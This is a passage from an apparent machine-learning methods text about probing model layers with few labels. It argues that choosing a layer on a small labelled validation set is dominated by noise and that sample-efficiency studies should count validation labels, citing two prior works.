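When labels are scarce, using them to choose a layer is a more serious problem than the extra computation. Someone with 32 labelled headlines might train on half and use the other half to choose a layer. With 16 headlines and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 12 points, so the search would pick a layer mostly by luck. The head would also have half as many examples to learn from. A fixed depth, or a choice based on unlabelled texts, is better in this case.

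Studies of sample efficiency should count the labels used for choosing settings as well as those used for training. When Uddin and colleagues trained probes on 64 examples, they used validation sets of up to 1,024. Meyoyan and Del Corro's smallest dataset had 7,000 examples, and they say it is still unclear how few their probes would need.
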